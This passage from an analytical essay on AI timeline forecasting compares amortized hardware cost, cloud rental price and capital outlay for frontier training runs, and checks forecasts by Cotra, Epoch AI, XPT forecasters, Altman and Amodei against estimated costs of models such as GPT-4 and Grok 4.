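Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is another forecast with adjustable inputs. It estimates the required computation from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, instead of from the brain. It combines investment in training with hardware price-performance to get what Epoch AI calls "physical FLOP", which is the same identity. Epoch AI's overview of the inputs does not specify whether investment means rent, used-up hardware value or the price of a cluster. The everyday sense of "investment" suggests the price of a cluster, but a price-performance figure that spreads a chip's cost over its life would require rent or used-up hardware value.

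Using other people's forecasts can bring a second cost measure into a model that started with one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters answered questions about catastrophic risks, including some on computing costs. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's spreadsheet. One question asked for the lowest price of one billion operations per second of processor speed. This is a purchase price, so converting it into FLOP per dollar requires an assumption about how long the processor runs. The converted answer replaced a number that Cotra had taken from rental prices.

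Another question asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment, and forecasters could have used any of the three measures to answer it. The tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a median forecast of $35 million for 2024. Cotra had projected $1 billion for 2025. With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46 percent to about 20 percent. Different cost measures could explain some of the gap between the spending forecasts, but probably not all of it. The forecasts differ by a factor of 29, while outlay exceeds amortized cost by a factor of about 11 for a 100-day run on new chips.

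### What 1 percent of GDP would buy

Cotra based her spending ceiling on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. AI researcher Rohin Shah summarized the rest of her reasoning in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*. Transformative AI would be worth more than either project, so a government might spend 1 percent of GDP a year on it for five years. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final run, the final run can cost 1 percent of one year's GDP.

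American GDP is now about $30.5 trillion, so the ceiling is about $305 billion. The table shows what that would mean for a 100-day run on new H100s, at the prices used above:

| What the 1 percent measures | Price of the cluster | Share of GDP | H100s | Computation in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | $3.3 trillion | 11% | 82 million | 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Cloud rental price | $2.0 trillion | 6.7% | 51 million | 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
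| Capital outlay | $305 billion | 1% | 7.6 million | 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

In the last row, the run's amortized cost would be about $28 billion, or less than 0.1 percent of GDP. Quoting "1 percent of GDP" without naming the cost measure leaves the size of the run uncertain by a factor of 11.

The larger clusters would also be hard to power. At full load, the servers for 82 million H100s would draw about 104 gigawatts, eighteen times the average consumption of New York City. Even the 7.6 million chips in the last row would need nearly 10 gigawatts. Spending the same money on newer chips would not reduce the power draw much, because the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat.

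Cotra's inputs put the ceiling in the middle row because she used a rental price. Her derivation of the ceiling fits that row less well because it relies on megaproject totals, which are cash budgets. The Manhattan Project's total, for example, included the full cost of the factories built for it. The budget behind her ceiling totals 5 percent of one year's GDP, which is not enough to buy a cluster worth 6.7 percent.

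A longer run could close that gap. If the project put its entire budget into one cluster, the final run would reach a rental price of 1 percent of GDP after about 133 days, or an amortized cost of 1 percent after about seven months. Both lengths are plausible. But the money would arrive over five years, so the first chips would be several years old when the last ones came. Spending the whole budget on the cluster would also leave nothing for buildings or staff. If the ceiling is read as a rental price, it therefore describes the most that a very determined government could do, which may be what a ceiling should describe.

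On the outlay reading, the limit would also take effect sooner. If spending grows from $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches 1 percent of GDP in about 2043. A 100-day run on a cluster worth 1 percent of GDP has a rental price of only 0.15 percent of GDP, which spending would reach around 2037. These dates ignore inflation and the gradual slowdown that Cotra built into her curves. Once spending reached the limit, it could grow only as fast as the economy, and further progress would have to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

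### A national project that buys its hardware

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI newsletter article, uses the same two megaprojects to estimate how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027, rather than when advanced AI will arrive. It assumes that the country consolidates private computing resources and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion today, and Apollo took 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion.

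Berg and Ho treat that money as a hardware budget. They assume the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware. The first year's money buys chips at the H100's price-performance of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, which improves by 30 percent in each of the next two years. All the chips run together for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the speed, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

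This calculation uses the outlay measure throughout. It uses speed per dollar of purchase price and states the length of the run. Chips bought in the first year count at full speed, which is correct because a chip does not slow down when its market price falls. On the amortized measure, their age would matter. Valued at the price-performance trend, the hardware bought over the three years would be worth about $440 billion when the run began, and the run would use up about $39 billion of that value. The amortized cost would be 0.13 percent of a year's GDP, compared with a hardware budget of 2.4 percent.

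Berg and Ho's project ends up with the equivalent of about 17 million H100s after three years of buying chips. If a forecaster instead treated one year's $244 billion as the rental price of a 100-day run, at $2.50 per H100-hour, that single year's budget would seem to provide 41 million H100s, more than twice as many.

Berg and Ho cross-check their figure against Nvidia's sales. If revenue keeps growing on trend and the country's chips go mostly to one project, they calculate that the project would have about 27 million H100 equivalents, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A purchase budget can be compared with Nvidia's sales because both count chip purchases. Berg and Ho acknowledge that the project's large demand could change chip prices substantially, which the budget does not account for. If chips became more expensive, the same budget would buy a smaller run.

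## Projected and actual spending on each measure

No government has tried Berg and Ho's project, so nobody can yet check its budget against actual spending. Several older forecasts of spending on a single run were for years that have now passed, but whether they look too high or too low depends on the cost measure. Most of the costs available for comparison are outside estimates.

### The largest runs since 2023

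Few training runs have published estimates on more than one measure. The table fills some of the gaps with calculated figures, which are marked with an asterisk. These figures are based on the assumptions that an H100 costs $68,600 including its share of the server and network, loses value in line with the trend in hardware price-performance, and rents for $2 an hour.

| Model | Amortized cost | Cloud rental price | Capital outlay |
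|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $40 million ($12–160 million) | $78 million | $800 million ($0.4–1.6 billion) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | $30 million ($6–150 million) | $191 million | about $600 million* ($0.1–2.4 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | about $50 million* | $170 million | about $1.1 billion* |
| Grok-2 (2024) | no estimate | $107 million | no estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | $140–650 million* | $170–790 million* | $2.7–6.9 billion* |
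| Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | $490 million | about $7 billion*, if the run took 100 days |

The rental prices for 2023 come from the 2024 AI Index. Those for 2024 come from the 2025 edition, as listed in *Charted*, a page from the Italian co-working company Nana Bianca. The page lists inflation-adjusted figures of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Gemini. These are nearly identical to the earlier rental estimates, so the 2024 entries are probably rental prices too. The ranges for GPT-4.5 reflect only uncertainty about the number of chips and the length of the run. Gemini's outlay assumes a 100-day run on two-year-old TPUs.

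Later editions of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* may not fill the gaps. The research chapter of the 2026 edition lists no section on training costs, and it reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models.

Grok 4 is the latest and largest model in the table. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train it. The rental method prices these at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The amortized method spreads the chips' purchase price over the time they take to become obsolete, charges the run for its share, and adds electricity. Both methods give $490 million, although rental prices are usually about twice amortized costs.

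The match comes partly from the fact that Epoch AI spreads the purchase price proportionally, which ignores the age of the chips. The H100 had been available for about two years when xAI trained Grok 4. At $68,600 a chip, Cottier and colleagues' formula gives about $350 million including electricity, and at $40,000 it gives about $220 million.

The number of chip-hours is also uncertain, because Epoch AI derived it from statements by xAI that it describes as often vague. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing that in 246 million chip-hours would have required the chips to run at 57 percent of their peak speed, above the usual 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent, the run would have taken 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million to rent. The 2026 AI Index, however, estimates Grok 4's training emissions at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide, less than half of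 Epoch AI's 154,000. If the whole difference came from chip-hours, the rental cost would be about $230 million.

### The hourly price behind the AI Index figures

The $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B looks high compared with the other entries. Epoch AI puts the model's training computation at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate it labels high-precision. H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about 27 million GPU-hours for the run, so the AI Index figure works out to a rent of more than $6 per GPU-hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $53 million.

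Meta's previous flagship, Llama 2 70B, cost $3 million in the AI Index, so the price rose 57-fold while the computation rose 45-fold. The cost of each operation should have fallen, since Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) finds that hardware gets about 30 percent cheaper a year for the same performance. H100s were scarce and expensive to rent in 2023 and early 2024, which probably explains why it rose instead.

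Estimating one model's cost from its predecessor's can carry over prices from a shortage. In its coverage of the 2025 AI Index, Tom's Hardware noted xAI's claim that Grok-3 used ten times as many GPUs as Grok-2, and suggested that Grok-3 could have cost $1 billion or more. Ten times Grok-2's $107 million is $1.07 billion. Epoch AI's later estimate for Grok 4, a bigger model than Grok-3, is less than half of that.

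Renting Grok 4's chip-hours would cost $890 million at the early 2025 spot price and about $1.6 billion at the rate implied for Llama 3.1. The choice of hourly price can therefore matter more than the choice between rental price and amortized cost.

As of July 2026, no published estimate had exceeded Grok 4's $490 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the record that month at about ten times GPT-4's cost, which closely matches the Grok 4 figure after adjusting for inflation. Developers have probably trained more expensive models since Grok 4, but outsiders cannot estimate their cost without chip counts or training times.

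### Altman and Amodei on their own costs

At an MIT event in April 2023, Sam Altman was asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, and he replied that it had cost more. He did not say which measure he was using. Both central estimates for the final run, $40 million and $78 million, are below $100 million. The $800 million figure for the cluster is so far above it that he probably did not mean that either.

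Altman's answer best fits the cost of the whole project. Amortized hardware, electricity and staff costs for GPT-4's development come to roughly $135 million to $190 million. Renting all the computing for development, including experiments, would have cost about $175 million. He could still have meant the final run alone, since the range for its amortized cost extends to $160 million.

Amodei said in 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. GPT-4.5 is the best candidate for the largest run of 2024, if OpenAI trained it in the months before its release in early 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the hardware for that run would have cost between $170 million and $790 million, so a billion dollars was too high by a factor of 1.3 to 6. The cluster itself cost several billion. The remark was inaccurate by either measure, but it was within the error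 of the estimates if Amodei meant rent and OpenAI used as many chips as the higher rental estimate assumes.

Cottier and colleagues also cite Amodei as expecting "up to ten billion-dollar training runs" over the following two years. The phrase could mean ten runs at $1 billion each or runs that cost $10 billion each. If it refers to rent, $10 billion would be too high for Anthropic itself, whose final runs in the first half of 2026 probably cost less than $3 billion in total. As the price of a cluster, $10 billion is modest by 2026 standards.

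### Cotra's billion dollars

Cotra forecast that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion at rental prices in 2020 dollars, or about $1.25 billion in 2025 dollars. That is 2.5 times Grok 4's cost of $490 million, or 1.4 times its cost at spot rental prices. The forecast would have been too low as a budget for buying the hardware, because a cluster that could train Grok 4 in 100 days cost about $7 billion.

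The comparison is slightly unfair to Cotra. As Hadshar notes, she was forecasting when a developer would first complete a run of a given size, and she expected publication to lag well behind. If a company finished a run twice as expensive as Grok 4 in 2025 and kept it private, her forecast was close. Hadshar adds in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra had a conservative case of $300 million, and that in 2022 she lowered her probability of a billion-dollar run by 2025. Grok 4's cost falls between her two cases.

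Her forecast of computation was more accurate than her forecast of spending. In 2020 she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by 2025, so a billion dollars would have bought 4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Spending was about half what she expected, but at Epoch AI's estimate each dollar bought 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 2.5 times her forecast, so the two errors largely canceled.

Her 2022 update raised the projected 2025 price-performance to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. A billion dollars would then have bought 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than seven times what Grok 4 used, so the errors in her forecast no longer cancelled out. A forecast of when some amount of computation becomes affordable can be right because two wrong inputs offset each other, and correcting only one of them can make it worse.

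### What the XPT forecasters were pricing

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting tournament, included a question about spending on the largest AI experiment for 2024, 2030 and 2050. The question covered unreleased models but did not specify a cost measure.

The forecasters were almost certainly thinking of rent or something close to it. In notes quoted by Hadshar, one team wrote that training costs had been stuck around $10 million for several years, and another that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. These are prices for a single run, and clusters for such runs would have cost ten to a hundred times as much. The question on processor prices did specify a measure, a chip's retail price on release. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the difference from Cotra's price of computation, which allowed for discounts.

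The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, with a 90 percent range of $10 million to $70 million. The median expert forecast was $60 million. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from earlier in 2022. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 in August, two months before the tournament closed. The run's rental price of $78 million was above the top of the superforecasters' range for a date more than two years away.

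The superforecasters did better on the amortized measure, at least at first. GPT-4 cost $40 million and Llama 3.1 about $50 million, both within their forecast range. GPT-4.5 cost at least $140 million. Assessments of the 2024 forecasts therefore depend on whether GPT-4.5 is counted, and the table gives the range with and without it.

| Projection | Against amortized cost | Against rental price | Against capital outlay |
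|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: $1 billion for 2025 | 2.5–3.6 times too high | 2.5 times too high | about 6 times too low |
| Epoch AI (2023): $380 million for 2025 | right within a factor of two | right within a factor of two | 18 times too low |
| Amodei: close to $1 billion for 2024 | 1.5–7 times too high | 1.3–6 times too high | 3–7 times too low |
| XPT superforecasters: $35 million for 2024 | 1.5–19 times too low | 5–23 times too low | 32–200 times too low |

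Epoch AI's 2023 projection toward 1 percent of GDP starts from a figure that covers only GPUs, so that figure was probably a little high on a like-for-like basis.

Only Cotra's and Amodei's projections are too high or too low depending on the measure. The superforecasters' were too low on all three, and their forecasts for later years have been even less accurate. Hadshar calculates a doubling time of 8.4 years from their answers for 2024 and 2050. At that rate, $35 million in 2024 grows to about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 cost more than that in 2025 by both of Epoch AI's estimates.

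The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 tournament questions that have resolved so far. The post does not discuss the question on compute spending, but it finds the same bias in forecasts on other questions. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts in the field had given them 24.6 percent. Individual forecasters also did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Training costs that grew 2.4-fold a year from the $10 million the team cited would have reached about $67 million by the end of 2024, which is nearly twice the superforecasters' median but still below the rental price of GPT-4.

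### Turning a gap in dollars into years

Dividing the logarithm of a gap in spending by the logarithm of the yearly growth gives the time that spending needs to close it:

> Delay in years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The table applies this to four gaps, using the historical growth in amortized cost, the 2.5-year doubling time that Hadshar takes from Cotra's model for the years after 2025, and the superforecasters' 8.4-year doubling time.

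| Gap | Example | Spending grows 2.4-fold a year | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubles every 8.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | rent and amortized cost | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| 6.7 | outlay and rent, 100 days at $2.50 an hour | 2.2 years | 6.9 years | 23 years |
| 11 | outlay and amortized cost, 100 days on new chips | 2.7 years | 8.6 years | 29 years |
| 20 | outlay and amortized cost, GPT-4 | 3.4 years | 11 years | 36 years |

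These delays apply only to spending. In a full timeline model, chips and algorithms also improve while spending catches up, so advanced AI is delayed by less.

At historical growth rates, confusing cloud rental price with amortized hardware cost shifts the projected date by less than a year, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a timeline model. At Cotra's slower growth rate, it shifts the date by 2.5 years.

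Spending grows at nearly the same rate on all three measures, 2.4-fold a year for amortized cost and 2.5-fold for both cloud rental price and capital outlay. After ten years, a forecast using the higher rate would be only 1.5 times as high as one using the lower rate. The forecasters' growth rates differ much more. Over ten years, spending would grow 16-fold at Cotra's doubling time and 2.3-fold at the superforecasters', but more than 6,000-fold on the historical trend. Nobody should expect the historical trend to hold for a decade, because the cost of a $490 million run would rise to about $3 trillion.

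Hadshar's test of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model helps to separate the effect of the starting level of spending from the effect of its growth. The model's default for the largest training run in 2023 is $60 million, which lies between GPT-4's amortized cost and its rental price. The tournament's experts also gave $60 million, though for 2024. Their inputs still moved the median arrival of transformative AI from 2036 to 2052, because they expected slower growth in spending and slower progress in algorithms. The superforecasters' inputs, which started at $35 million, moved it to 2065. At the 34 to 91 percent yearly growth that Epoch AI assumed, starting at $35 million instead of $60 million accounts for only ten months to two years of that 29-year delay.

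Growth measured between just two models is less reliable because the two estimates may use different methods. Over the two years and four months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, the amortized estimates grew 2.9-fold a year and the rental estimates 2.2-fold. The amortized rate is higher partly because Epoch AI spread the hardware cost differently for the two models. Using an amortized cost of $350 million for Grok 4 lowers the rate to 2.5-fold.

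### Comparing a company's bill with one run

News reports of AI spending usually give a company's yearly total or the price of a data center. Comparing either figure with a forecast for a single training run makes the forecast look far too low.

Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 expenses at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule and so counts $2 billion of research compute for 2024. All of these are cloud expenses, so they are comparable with rental prices. The $3 billion for training is 86 times the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million. It is also 4 to 18 times the estimated rent for GPT-4.5, because it covers many runs besides the largest.

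The error is larger for 2026. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Cotra's path, which doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025, reaches $1.4 billion in 2026 and does not pass $40 billion until late 2035. The $40 billion covers far more than final runs, so comparing it with her path would wrongly suggest that spending was almost ten years ahead of her forecast. The upper limit for final runs in the first half of the year is $3 billion, about twice Cotra's figure, and the largest single run may have cost less than she projected.

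The mismatch also grows over time. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending rises about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.4-fold growth in the cost of a run. At those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's compute spending to the cost of the largest run would grow 1.7-fold a year. Applying Anthropic's growth rate to GPT-4's $40 million would predict a run costing about $8 billion by the start of 2027, compared with $1.1 billion from the trend for single runs.

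Comparing data center spending with Cotra's figure for 2025 mixes different cost measures and different scopes of spending. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front, which is 38 times her figure, but renting the whole site for a 90-day run costs about $3 billion, or three times her figure.
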